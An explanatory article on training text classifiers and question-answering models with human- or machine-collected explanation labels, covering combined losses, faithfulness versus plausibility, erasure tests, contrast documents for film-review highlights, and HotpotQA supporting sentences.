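# Training models to explain their predictions with collected explanation labels

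## What explanation labels are and how models are trained on them

In supervised machine learning, developers train a model on examples that pair an input with the answer the model should give. Some training sets also record why that answer is right. For example, a model that classifies customer reviews as positive or negative might be trained on the review "The kettle looks lovely, but the handle came off after two days." The answer, *negative*, is the end-task label. An annotator could justify it with a highlight, which consists of words, phrases or sentences selected from the input, such as "the handle came off after two days". Or the annotator could write a free-text explanation, such as "Nobody can pour safely from a kettle without a handle, and that matters more than its looks." Either one becomes an explanation label when developers use it as a training target. Many papers call this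 label a rationale.

A highlight can only mark parts of the text, whereas a free-text explanation can add knowledge that the text lacks, such as what a kettle's handle is for. Highlights range from single words to whole sentences, such as those marked as support for the answers in HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets with textual explanations and adds a third type, structured explanations, whose writers follow rules about form. One common rule requires a chain of facts, such as "pouring from a kettle takes a handle; this kettle's handle came off; so this kettle does not work."

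In more than 90% of the datasets in that review, people (crowd workers, students, domain experts or the researchers themselves) supplied the explanations. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification*, found that asking for highlights at most doubles annotation time on simple tasks, and that annotators who agree on the label often highlight different parts of the text.

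In 2021, collecting labels automatically mostly meant scraping websites or merging existing datasets. Now a language model can write them. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, needed word-level highlights to train a filter that catches unsafe requests to chatbots. They asked GPT-4o-mini both why each request was safe and why it was unsafe, so one of the questions always rested on a false premise. If the replies rejected the false premise and accepted the true one, they kept the words that both replies had highlighted. If the replies accepted the false premise, they discarded the highlights and trained on only the safe/unsafe label for that request.

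Wiegreffe and Marasović distinguish three uses for explanation labels. The labels can serve as extra supervision to improve a model's performance on its end task, train a model to generate its own explanations, or give researchers a reference for grading a model's explanations.

### The combined loss

A loss is a number that measures how far a model's output is from its target, and training adjusts the model to make that number smaller. To train on both kinds of label at once, developers add two losses together:

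$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{expl}}$$

The first term rewards the model for putting high probability on the end-task label, and the second rewards it for reproducing the annotator's explanation. For highlights, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) compute the second term word by word in *What to Learn, and How*. The model outputs a probability that each word belongs to the highlight, and the loss averages the errors over the text. For free text, the second term falls as the model gives more probability to each successive word of the annotator's sentence. Producing the explanation is then an auxiliary task, a training objective alongside the main one.

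The weight λ sets how much the explanation counts. When λ is zero, the model is an ordinary classifier. Developers usually try several values and keep the one that works best on held-out examples. Islam and Surdeanu instead learn the balance during training. They scale each loss down by a learned uncertainty and add a penalty on the uncertainties, because training could otherwise reduce the total loss just by increasing them.

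Training on explanation labels improves prediction accuracy less than one might expect. Carton and colleagues describe significant accuracy gains from explanation labels as "elusive" in earlier work. Their own refinements raised accuracy by 3% on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, and by 0.4% on e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

Neither term in the formula measures how the model reached its answer, which is a bigger gap for anyone who wants to understand the model. A model could call the kettle review negative because it contains the word "but", separately learn to highlight mentions of broken parts, and still bring both terms close to zero.

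### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation can be judged by its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, or by its faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes what determined the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate the two and that doing so is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

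Overlap with human explanation labels measures plausibility, and a method that scores higher on it can be less faithful. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) found this when comparing ways of scoring which words mattered to a classifier. On film reviews, it applied two methods to the same classifier. One used the classifier's attention weights, the internal numbers that set how much each word contributes to its summary of the text. The other, LIME, altered the input many times and fitted a simple model to the resulting changes in output. Attention agreed better with the human highlights (0.417 against 0.280, on a scale where 1 is perfect), but LIME was better at finding words whose removal changed the classifier's output (0.187 against 0.129).

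Plausibility and faithfulness sometimes increase together. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), plausibility scores from GPT-4o rose with a measure of faithfulness based on interventions inside the model, although the sample was small. Plausibility may therefore be weak evidence of faithfulness, but faithfulness still needs to be tested.

### Four arrangements

How much an explanation can reveal depends partly on how developers wire it to the answer.

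The simplest design is a shared encoder, a network that turns the text into vectors of numbers, followed by two small output layers, one that gives the answer and one that marks words. Islam and Surdeanu's filter works this way. The answer is computed from the whole text rather than from the highlights, so a bad highlight cannot affect it. For the same reason, the design doesn't guarantee that the highlights are faithful. A developer could delete the explanation layer after training without changing any answer. Sharing an encoder makes it more likely that the two outputs rest on the same information, but Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, point out that a large model might learn both tasks without sharing anything relevant. Islam and Surdeanu had to evaluate faithfulness separately, and the results supported their highlights.

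An explain-then-predict model writes an explanation before its answer. When a single language model writes both, the explanation can influence the answer because the model computes the answer from text that includes it. But that text also includes the original input, so the answer need not depend on the explanation. A stricter version uses two models and gives the second only the explanation, so the second model's answer must depend on it. This setup doesn't reveal why the first model wrote that explanation, and the first model may have computed an answer before writing it.

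The strict version also lowers accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues tried it with T5, a language model from Google, on a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions. Models given human-written explanations and the answer choices got 85% right without seeing the questions and 90% when they saw them. On a later version of the dataset, the scores were 69% and 81%. The gap is unsurprising, since people write explanations to go with a question. When the explanations came from the first model in the chain instead of from people, accuracy on the earlier version dropped to 53%.

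Predict-then-explain reverses the order, so the model answers first and then writes an explanation with that answer in view. The written explanation therefore had no part in producing the answer, but it may or may not describe what did. It could still be accurate if the same internal processing drives both outputs, and Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for signs of that in a T5 model that answers first. They added random noise to its input and found that answers and explanations degraded at about the same noise level. They then masked the words to which the answer was most sensitive and retrained the model, and the explanations got worse by more than when they masked words at random. They treat both results as a sanity check that a faithful explainer would have to pass, but that an unfaithful one might also pass.

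The fourth arrangement, select-then-predict, gives the strongest guarantee that the classifier used only the highlighted text. A selector chooses part of the text, and a classifier predicts the answer from that part alone. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) train the two separately, so the classifier never sees an unselected word in training or in use. If the highlight is "the handle came off after two days", the classifier cannot have used the word "lovely".

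A word left out of the highlight can still influence the selector's decision, though. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the example of a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but says the writer was disappointed by its length. The selector has learned from human highlights, and people rarely give "Iran" as a reason for disliking a film. If "Iran" predicts negative reviews even more reliably than "disappointed" does in the training data, the selector can decide on *negative* because of "Iran" but pass along "disappointed", having learned only that this pairing worked in training. The classifier then answers *negative*. The highlight accurately shows what the classifier read but gives the reader the wrong reason for the prediction.

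In practice, the classifier may infer the answer from which positions the selector highlights. Jacovi and Goldberg tried to guess the answers of select-then-predict models from the pattern of highlighted positions, with all the words hidden. For one such model on IMDB film reviews, they succeeded 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. The selector's choices therefore carried information about the answer, though this doesn't prove that the classifier used it. Select-then-predict models also tend to make more mistakes than models that read the whole text. In figures that Jacovi and Goldberg collected, the method of Jain and colleagues increased the number of errors by between 0% (on MultiRC) and 90% (on a set of short film-review sentences).

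### Testing an explanation

Since no arrangement settles the matter by design, researchers test explanations after training. An erasure test removes the cited part of the input and checks whether the model's output changes. DeYoung and colleagues turned this into two measures, both based on the probability that the model gives to its original answer:

- Comprehensiveness is the probability with the full text minus the probability with the highlight removed. A high value means that the model needed the highlighted words.
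- Sufficiency is the probability with the full text minus the probability with only the highlight kept. Here a *low* value is good, as it means that the highlighted words were enough.

The numbers in this example, which uses the kettle review again, are invented. A model gives *negative* a probability of 0.92 on the full text. It gives 0.88 when shown only the highlight, "the handle came off after two days", so sufficiency is 0.04. It gives 0.30 when shown only the remainder, "The kettle looks lovely, but", so comprehensiveness is 0.62. With these scores, the highlight looks faithful. The model that relies on the word "but" also starts at 0.92 and outputs the same highlight, but it gives 0.55 on the highlight alone and 0.90 on the remainder. Its sufficiency is 0.37 and its comprehensiveness is 0.02. A human grader would score the two explanations equally because they contain the same words.

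Erasure tests have their own weaknesses. A text with words removed is unlike the texts the model saw in training, so the output may change because of the gap rather than the loss of those particular words. Carton and colleagues found that replacing words with a blank token hurt an ordinary model more than deleting them. Training the model on shortened texts fixes this mismatch but causes label leakage, in which the shape of a highlight gives away the answer. If annotators mark different parts of the text for different labels, a model can learn that pattern and ignore the words. Erasure tests can also fail when words are repeated. If a review says "great" twice and the highlight covers only one of them, removing it may change nothing, even though "great" was the reason for the prediction.

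A free-text explanation isn't part of the input, so researchers can't test it by erasing it. Instead, they often measure simulatability, which is how well an observer, either a person or another model, can predict the model's outputs after reading the explanation. The usual score is the gain in accuracy over predicting without the explanation. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), explanations from current language models improved such predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, so they gave observers real but modest information about the models. However, an explanation can raise the score simply by giving away the answer. Asking a language model to explain itself can also change its answer, which is one reason *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions whether existing faithfulness tests suit such explanations at all.

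### Human reasons and model reasons

Better human explanations would not solve the problem, because they explain why a label is correct rather than why the model made its prediction. The annotator's note about the kettle, for example, gives reasons for the label *negative*. If the model calls the review positive, a faithful explanation would have to identify what caused the error, perhaps the word "lovely", and no explanation label in the training set contains that information. Even when the model is right, it may be relying on a pattern in the data that no annotator noticed. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg, in their paper on evaluation, want human explanation labels kept out of faithfulness tests entirely.

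The labels may also not capture the annotators' own reasons. In *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, Tan (2022) draws on psychology to argue that people can predict something without being able to explain it. Most people can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can say why in any detail. People also report their own thinking badly. In studies of admissions decisions, for instance, evaluators used legitimate criteria to justify preferences that rested on race. Everyday explanations also leave out most of the steps. In one e-SNLI example that Tan quotes, the annotator had to explain why it follows that men are attending a festival, but just restated that they are attending it.

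Annotators' explanations also depend heavily on what researchers ask for. Tan compares two projects on the sentiment of film reviews. In one, researchers asked for the most important words that would tell someone to see the film, and in the other, they asked for all words that reflect the sentiment. The same model, if it marks every relevant word, would do well against the second set of highlights and badly against the first. Tan also thinks highlights are limited because they show which words support a label but not how they support it ("evidence alone does not explain"). Tan still expects incomplete explanations to be useful for training if researchers study what people tend to leave out.

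## Phrases highlighted in film reviews, and later highlight training

A film review runs to several hundred words, but its end-task label records only whether it was positive or negative. A classifier has to work out which words mattered by comparing many reviews, and each one takes time to annotate. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) proposed having annotators also mark the phrases that led to their judgment. An annotator who has just judged a review already knows roughly which phrases these are, so marking them should take little extra effort. Zaidan and colleagues suspected that this would sometimes be a better use of an annotator's time than labelling more reviews.

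Zaidan and colleagues used 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative IMDb reviews, which other researchers had sorted by the reviewers' numerical ratings. Annotators had to highlight the most important words and phrases that recommended the film or, in a negative review, advised against seeing it. The sample highlights included "you will enjoy the hell out of American Pie" and "don't go see this movie". The researchers wanted enough highlights to make a convincing case, but they told annotators not to search a paragraph for more and let them skim plot summaries. The highlights were therefore deliberately incomplete, which caused problems later.

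One of the three authors highlighted phrases in 1,800 reviews while seeing the correct label for each, and marked an average of 8.55 phrases per review. All the training experiments used this one person's highlights.

To see how other people would highlight phrases, the team gave 150 reviews to two of the paper's authors and two paid students. The most sparing annotator marked 5 phrases per review and the most thorough marked 11. If any overlap counts as agreement, 76% to 91% of each annotator's phrases matched a phrase marked by at least one of the others. Agreement between pairs ranged from 40% to 80%, and was lowest when measured as the share of a thorough annotator's phrases that a sparing one had also marked. Occasionally two annotators used the same words to support opposite verdicts. One highlighted a passage beginning "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as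 a reason to call a review positive, and another highlighted part of that passage as a reason to call the review negative.

Highlighting roughly doubled the annotation time for three of the four:

| Annotator | Label only (minutes per kilobyte of text) | Label and highlights | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First student | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.6 |
| Second student | 0.11 | 0.51 | 4.5 |
| First author | 0.15 | 0.29 | 1.9 |
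| Second author | 0.42 | 1.01 | 2.4 |

The second student's ratio is so high mainly because this student labelled reviews faster than anyone else. With highlighting included, the student's pace was in the middle of the group.

### Contrast documents

The classifier was a linear support vector machine (SVM). It gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words that occur in a review, together with a constant, and answers *positive* if the total is above zero and *negative* if it is below. Let $x_i$ be review $i$, written as a list of 17,744 zeros and ones that record which words of the vocabulary occur in it. (The real lists are also rescaled to a common length, which doesn't affect the argument.) Let $w$ be the list of weights, and let $y_i$ be the label, +1 or −1. Ordinary training looks for small weights that satisfy

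$$y_i \,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1$$

for as many reviews as possible. In words, the total should fall on the correct side of zero with some room to spare.

Zaidan and colleagues added a second requirement. They deleted one highlighted phrase from the review and called the remainder, $v_{ij}$, a contrast document. The remainder has lost some of the evidence for the label, so a good classifier should be less sure of it, by some margin $\mu$:

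$$y_i \,(w \cdot x_i - w \cdot v_{ij}) \ge \mu$$

The classifier may still label the contrast document correctly, as long as it is more confident about the original. Everything the two versions share cancels out in the subtraction, which leaves only the words that occur in the deleted phrase and nowhere else in the review. The weights of those words must therefore add up to at least $\mu$ in the direction of the correct label.

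No set of weights will satisfy every requirement, so each one gets an allowance $\xi$ for falling short, and training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \xi_i + C_{\text{contrast}} \sum_{i,j} \xi_{ij}$$

The first term keeps the weights small, and the two constants set how heavily to penalize violations of each requirement. $C_{\text{contrast}}$ plays the same role as λ in the combined loss. Dividing the contrast requirement by $\mu$ puts it in the same form as the ordinary one, so $(x_i - v_{ij})/\mu$ can serve as another training example with label $y_i$, and standard SVM software can train the model.

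The kettle review shows the effect, again with invented numbers. Suppose the classifier gives "lovely" a weight of 0.5, "but" a weight of −1.5, "off" a weight of −0.1 and every other word zero. The total is −1.1, which gives the correct label and meets the first requirement. Deleting "the handle came off after two days" raises the total by only 0.1, to −1.0. If $\mu$ is 0.5, training has to add another 0.4 of negative weight to words in that phrase, such as "handle" and "off".

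The contrast requirement makes the highlighted words count without lowering the weight on other words, such as "but". This suits incomplete highlights, because the method doesn't treat an unmarked word as irrelevant. However, the classifier can satisfy every requirement and still rely on a bad cue.

The highlights change how this classifier reaches its answers, but it never outputs them or any other explanation. Unlike a separate explanation layer, the contrast requirement acts on the weights that produce the answer. This is close to requiring comprehensiveness during training. DeYoung and colleagues later built the comprehensiveness measure on the same contrast documents.

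### What the highlights were worth

With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% without highlights to 92.2% with them, which removed about a third of the errors. Highlighting only half of the reviews gave most of this gain, with an accuracy of 91.7%. Zaidan and colleagues also simulated a lazy annotator by keeping a random share of the highlights in every review, and the results were about the same as when a share of the reviews was highlighted in full.

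They then trained ordinary SVMs on reviews with parts removed and tested them on whole reviews. Removing the highlighted phrases lowered accuracy significantly, so the highlights did cover much of the useful evidence. Training on only the highlights lowered it even more. The unmarked text evidently also contained patterns that a classifier could use and that the annotator had perhaps not noticed.

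Whether highlighting is worthwhile depends on what else the annotators could do with the time. If it doubles the time per review, 800 highlighted reviews take about as long as 1,600 plain ones. The highlighted reviews gave 89.3% accuracy and the plain ones 88.5%, which slightly favours highlighting. But the test set held only 200 reviews, so the gap is fewer than two reviews, and Zaidan and colleagues did not test whether it was significant. A mixture looks more efficient, since 400 highlighted and 400 plain reviews gave 89.2% and would take about as long as 1,200 plain ones. For an annotator like the second student, though, 800 highlighted reviews would take as long as 3,600 plain ones. The plain labels in this dataset also took almost no annotator time, because the reviewers had supplied the ratings themselves.

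A modern version of the comparison found that highlights helped less than additional labelled reports. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?*, trained networks to identify from pathology reports at which of 69 sites in the body a cancer began. They started with 87,252 reports and added 96,679 highlights by specialists, each as a separate short training example. Accuracy went from 88.5% to 88.8%, which is within the margin of error. Adding 96,679 more labelled reports instead raised it to 90.3%. A second, stronger network scored 90.0% with the original reports, 90.4% with the highlights added and 90.8% with the extra reports instead. Metzner and colleagues recommend annotating new reports if accuracy is the goal. However, they matched the number of added examples and not the hours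 spent on them, so the result doesn't settle which is the better use of annotators' time.

Their removal tests help explain the small gain. A network trained only on the highlights scored 80.1%, and one trained on the reports with the highlights cut out scored 88.1%, almost as high as one trained on the full reports. The highlights covered about 4% of the text, and the other 96% apparently contained nearly all the same information.

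### Modelling the annotator

In a follow-up, Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, dealt with incomplete highlighting more directly, by modelling how a person decides what to mark. Their training objective multiplies two probabilities:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) \cdot p_\phi(r \mid x, y, \theta)$$

The first is the probability that an ordinary classifier, with word weights θ, gives to the correct label. The second is the probability of the annotator's highlights $r$, given θ and a set of numbers φ that describe the annotator's habits. These habits include how often they start a highlight, how long their highlights tend to run and whether they stop at punctuation. If an annotator highlights few words, φ can account for an important word left unmarked, so the missing highlight is not necessarily evidence that the word is unimportant.

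Apart from punctuation and a handful of words like "not" and "very", the highlight predictor has no access to the words themselves, only to their weights in the classifier. If annotators keep highlighting "great", training can make those highlights more probable only by raising the weight of "great" in the classifier. A separate explanation layer could learn that people highlight "great" without changing the classifier. Zaidan and Eisner chose this design because they wanted better classifications and did not care about predicting highlights for their own sake. The design also provides a link that faithful explanations need, since the predicted highlights depend on the same weights that produce the answer. Later designs with two output layers on a shared encoder lack this link.

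With only 100 training reviews from each of four annotators, the new method raised accuracy from 70–73% without highlights to 74–77% with them. The older contrast method reached 72–75% on the same data. The new method also outperformed the contrast method on the larger set, although the difference was not significant at every size.

Two details resemble problems that appeared in later work. First, accuracy was noticeably lower unless Zaidan and Eisner scaled down the highlight term, typically to between 1/300 and 1/50 of its natural size. A hundred reviews supply a hundred labels but about 74,000 decisions on whether a word is highlighted, and these outweighed the labels. Second, the finer details of φ made the model better at predicting highlights but hardly affected accuracy. Nearly all of the benefit came from two numbers that tied highlights to word weights and four that described where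 highlights start and stop.

### Highlights without annotators

Yessenalina, Choi and Cardie (2010), in *Automatically generating annotator rationales to improve sentiment classification*, replaced the human highlights with automatic ones and got similar accuracy on the same film reviews with the same contrast method. They ran OpinionFinder, an existing program that detects positive and negative expressions, and kept the sentences whose overall tone matched the review's label. Accuracy was 91.78% with these automatic highlights and 91.61% with human highlights, a difference that was not significant. Using both together gave 92.50%. If highlights help by passing on a person's reasons, a crude substitute should have helped much less than the human highlights did.

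The two kinds of highlight overlapped only moderately (an F-score of 49.5%, where 100% is a perfect match), so the program was not just reproducing the human choices. Highlighting a random quarter of the sentences in each review gave 90.00%, against 88.56% with no highlights. Random highlights therefore produced nearly half the gain that human highlights did, although neither a person nor a program had chosen them as reasons. They can help because a random sentence from a positive review is somewhat more likely to contain praise than criticism, and the contrast requirement turns that into a hint about the sentence's words. On reviews of books, DVDs and videos, which are shorter and stay closer to the point, random sentences did about as well as carefully chosen ones.

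A highlighted phrase can be a good reason to a human reader but still mislead a classifier trained on it. In one positive review, the annotator highlighted "It's just about impossible to hate," a sentence that OpinionFinder left out. A person understands the sentence as praise, but a classifier that adds up the weights of single words learns from it that "impossible" and "hate" are signs of a good film.

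These results weaken the case for paying people to highlight, at least in sentiment analysis, where ready-made tools could already detect praise and criticism in 2010. Human highlights were still significantly better than random sentences, and combining them with automatic highlights gave some further benefit.

### Highlights in neural networks

Later researchers used the same highlights to train networks that do output explanations. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (Strout, Zhang and Mooney, 2019) compares two versions of a network that turns each sentence of a review into a vector and classifies the weighted sum of these vectors. One version weighted each sentence by the predicted probability that a person would highlight it, which it learned to estimate from the 2007 highlights. The other learned its weights from the end-task labels alone. Either version can explain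 an answer by showing the three sentences with the largest weights.

The network trained on highlights classified 90.0% of reviews correctly and the other network 88.5%, a difference of three reviews out of 200. The explanations differed more. For 166 reviews that both networks had classified correctly, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compared the sentences each network had selected and chose the set that better supported the classification. They preferred the highlight-trained network's sentences for 43% of the reviews and the other network's for 20%, and rated the two sets equal for the rest. The network without highlight training tended to select plot summary, which gives little evidence of the reviewer's opinion.

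The workers were judging plausibility. In both networks, a heavily weighted sentence contributes more to the classifier's input vector, so the explanations have some connection to the answer, but Strout and colleagues did not run an erasure test. On the few reviews that both networks got wrong, the highlight-trained network tended to show sentences that supported its mistaken answer, while the other more often showed sentences that supported the correct one. It isn't obvious which is better, and Strout and colleagues leave the question open. Sentences that support the mistake may reveal what caused it, but they also make it more persuasive.

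Incomplete highlights made such explanations hard to score automatically. If a network selects a relevant phrase that the 2007 annotator skipped, the phrase counts as an error. For the ERASER benchmark, DeYoung and colleagues therefore hired two people to mark *all* the evidence in the 200 test reviews. Exhaustive highlights covered 19.1% of the text in one batch of reviews, whereas the original kind of highlights covered 7.45% of another batch. The new annotators agreed well, scoring 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

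Highlight training showed little benefit on film reviews in the benchmark. DeYoung and colleagues trained a select-then-predict model with and without the human highlights. Its classification score was 91.4 with them and 92.0 without. Training on them also slightly reduced the overlap between the model's selections and the exhaustive highlights, from 0.322 to 0.285. One possible reason is that the model learned from the training highlights to mark sparingly. On e-SNLI, where the annotators' highlights are short and follow fixed rules, training on them nearly doubled the overlap and raised the classification score from 90.3 to 91.7.

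By then there was also less room for improvement, because pretraining had raised accuracy far more than highlights ever did. A classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on large amounts of text, scored 97.0 on the full text of the film reviews without using highlights.

### Why highlight training often fails

On harder tasks, accuracy can still improve, and the highlights contain useful information. Carton and colleagues worked with MultiRC, where the task is to decide whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is true. An ordinary BERT classifier got 68.1% right. The same classifier, with no further training, got about 74% when it was given only the sentences that people had highlighted, so a model that learned to find those sentences should have gained several points. But a standard select-then-predict model trained on the highlights scored 67.0%,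 lower than the BERT classifier trained without them.

To find out why, they damaged the human highlights in controlled ways. Removing words quickly made the highlights less useful, and with about 40% removed, they were no better than the full text. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. The usual loss is therefore the wrong objective, because it penalises missed and extra words equally. The highlights also varied in quality. For about a quarter of the examples, the classifier gave the wrong answer when given only the highlight, and in some of these it would have been right with the full text.

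They tried four remedies:

- penalising missed words more heavily than surplus ones
- selecting whole sentences instead of single words
- tagging the selected words as important, while leaving the rest of the text visible
- ignoring highlights from which the classifier could not get the right answer

The first three remedies helped on MultiRC, where the best combination reached 71.2%. That combination penalized the model five times as much for missing a highlighted word as for marking an extra one. The fourth remedy did not help on any dataset, possibly because it left too few highlights to learn from. On FEVER, where the model checks claims against Wikipedia, accuracy rose from 90.2% to 91.5%. The small gain on e-SNLI was not significant. The search covered 72 variants on each of the first two datasets, so adding highlights to a model without such a search would probably bring smaller gains.

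Tagging words instead of hiding the others lets the classifier read the whole text again, which gives up the main attraction of select-then-predict. Carton and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves only a weak guarantee that the tagged words drove the answer. The highlights from their most accurate models therefore need a separate test of faithfulness.

### Adding distracting text

A model that has learned to pick out relevant sentences should ignore irrelevant ones. Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* by inserting a misleading sentence into each test passage. For example, they added "Jason Bourne was unmarried" to a passage supporting the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married". The added sentence resembles the claim but is irrelevant to it, so the correct answer stays the same.

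Select-then-predict models mostly lost fewer points after the insertion than full-text models. On FEVER, a select-then-predict model trained without human highlights lost 5.2 points, while a full-text model lost 12.8. Training on human highlights made the losses larger. The table gives the select-then-predict model's scores before and after the insertion. SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, has no human highlights, so Chen and colleagues used the sentence containing the answer instead.

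| Dataset | Trained without highlights | Trained with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 87.8 → 82.6 | 90.2 → 81.4 |
| MultiRC | 65.4 → 63.6 | 68.7 → 63.7 |
| SQuAD | 77.1 → 56.5 | 86.5 → 56.5 |

The final scores are nearly the same in each row, though Chen and colleagues stress the larger drops. A fairer reading is that highlight training added 2 to 9 points on ordinary text, and the misleading sentence removed that gain.

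The sentences each model selected suggest how this happened. On MultiRC, the highlight-trained model selected the inserted sentence 59% of the time, against 36% for the model trained without highlights. It was also much better at selecting the sentences that people had marked. It had probably learned features that supporting sentences tend to have, such as sharing words with the question, and the inserted sentence was built to have those features. Human annotators pick sentences for their meaning, but the labels record only which sentences they picked.

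As a remedy, Chen and colleagues inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and trained the selector to reject them. This cut the highlight-trained model's loss from 8.8 points to 3.9 on FEVER, but only from 5.0 to 4.6 on MultiRC.

### Training attention on highlights

Much recent work trains a network's attention weights to match the highlights, particularly for detecting hate speech. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) adds a loss term for this, but only for posts labelled as offensive or hateful, since annotators have nothing to mark in an inoffensive post. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) compares training on a single agreed set of highlights with training on targets that preserve the annotators' disagreements. Both treat the attention weights as the model's explanation. This calls for caution, because matching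 attention to human highlights raises plausibility by construction, while a network has many sets of attention weights, and those not trained to match the highlights can still carry different information to the answer. *X-MuTeST* (2026) also starts by training attention on human highlights, but then replaces the highlights with the words that a separate explanation method scores highest.

The broadest recent test of whether this helps accuracy is *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025), which trained four small language models on 14 tasks, with and without an attention loss. Highlights improved the average score in 6 to 8 of the 14 tasks, depending on the model, about as many as would be expected if they made no difference. Only 10 of the 56 combinations of model and task showed a consistent gain by the researchers' own check, which used just three training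 runs per set-up, and half of those 10 were BERT's.

Highlights helped most clearly when the test texts differed from the training texts. In one task, the model had to decide whether a sentence argues for or against something, such as a minimum wage. BERT's score improved by 1% when the test covered the same topics as the training data and by 14% when it covered new ones. Training on highlights may have made BERT rely less on the vocabulary of particular topics and more on the wording of arguments in general. The other three models showed no reliable gain on this task.

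Kamp and colleagues also tried to predict which highlights would be worth training on. Sufficiency was a poor predictor, and Metzner and colleagues also got inconsistent results when they used it to filter their clinical highlights. On a hate-speech dataset with several annotators per post, training on every word that any annotator had highlighted mostly worked better than training only on the words that all of them had highlighted. This fits Carton and colleagues' finding that omissions do more damage than additions. It also suggests that an instruction to mark only the most important phrases, though sensible in 2007, may be wrong for training these models.

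## Supporting sentences in HotpotQA as a second training task

A film review usually gives several reasons for its verdict, so a classifier can miss one and still be right. Missing a piece of information is more likely to cause an error on a multi-hop question, because the answer depends on more than one document. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) collected 112,779 questions intended to be multi-hop for *HOTPOTQA*. The question writers also marked the sentences needed to answer them, and these supporting sentences became a second training target.

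One question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the album *Apple* came out. The answer is Malfunkshun. The worker marked two sentences in a Wikipedia paragraph about another album, *Return to Olympus*:

- *Return to Olympus* is the only album by Malfunkshun, an alternative rock band.
- It came out after the band had split up and its lead singer, Andrew Wood (later of Mother Love Bone), had died.

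The worker also marked three sentences in the paragraph about Mother Love Bone:

- Mother Love Bone was a rock band that formed in Seattle in 1987.
- Its frontman, Andrew Wood, helped it rise in the Seattle music scene.
- Wood died days before the planned release of its first album, *Apple*.

The sentence about *Apple* identifies the member as Wood, and the two about *Return to Olympus* name Wood's earlier band. The sentence about Seattle may not be needed to answer the question.

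### How workers made the labels

In pilot tests, workers who saw an arbitrary set of paragraphs could rarely think of a sensible question that needed all of them. Yang and colleagues therefore paired paragraphs using Wikipedia's links. When an article's opening paragraph links to another article, the two usually have something in common that a question can use. For example, to find out when Radiohead's singer was born, a reader first learns from the band's article that the singer is Thom Yorke and then looks up Yorke. They restricted the linked articles to a hand-picked set because workers struggled with broad subjects, such as countries, and technical ones, such as internet protocols. About a quarter of the questions instead compare two entries from the same list, such as two basketball players.

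Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read a pair of paragraphs, wrote a question and its answer, and marked the sentences that determined the answer. Yang and colleagues then searched Wikipedia for paragraphs that shared words with the question, and mixed eight of them with the original two as distractors. The model has to find the answer and the supporting sentences among all ten. The training set has about 90,000 questions. The development set and the two test sets have 7,405 each, and include only questions that an early model could not answer with confidence.

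To measure agreement, the researchers had at least three more workers answer 1,000 of the questions and mark sentences, then compared the original worker's response with the closest new ones. The answers scored 91.4 out of 100 for word overlap, but the answer and the full set of sentences both matched exactly for only 52.3% of the questions. Comparing every worker with all the others and keeping the best match raised this to 84.6%. Workers agreed less on sentences than on answers, possibly because choosing sentences is more subjective.

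### The baseline and the joint score

The baseline is a recurrent network that reads the question and all ten paragraphs and turns each word into a vector. One set of output layers predicts where the answer starts and ends, or whether it is just "yes" or "no". A separate classifier takes the vectors at the start and end of each sentence and outputs a probability $p_i$ that sentence $i$ is a supporting one. With $z_i$ equal to 1 for marked sentences and 0 for the rest, the explanation term of the combined loss is

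$$L_{\text{expl}} = -\sum_i \big[\, z_i \log p_i + (1 - z_i) \log (1 - p_i) \,\big]$$

The two tasks share an encoder, so training on the sentence labels can improve the vectors that the answer layers use. However, those layers can still use information from sentences that the classifier labels as non-supporting.

Yang and colleagues score answers and sentences by precision, recall and F1. For an answer, precision is the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer, and recall is the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave. For supporting sentences, the same two shares count whole sentences. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The joint score multiplies across the two tasks before taking the mean:

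$$P_{\text{joint}} = P_{\text{ans}} P_{\text{sup}}, \qquad R_{\text{joint}} = R_{\text{ans}} R_{\text{sup}}, \qquad F_{\text{joint}} = \frac{2 P_{\text{joint}} R_{\text{joint}}}{P_{\text{joint}} + R_{\text{joint}}}$$

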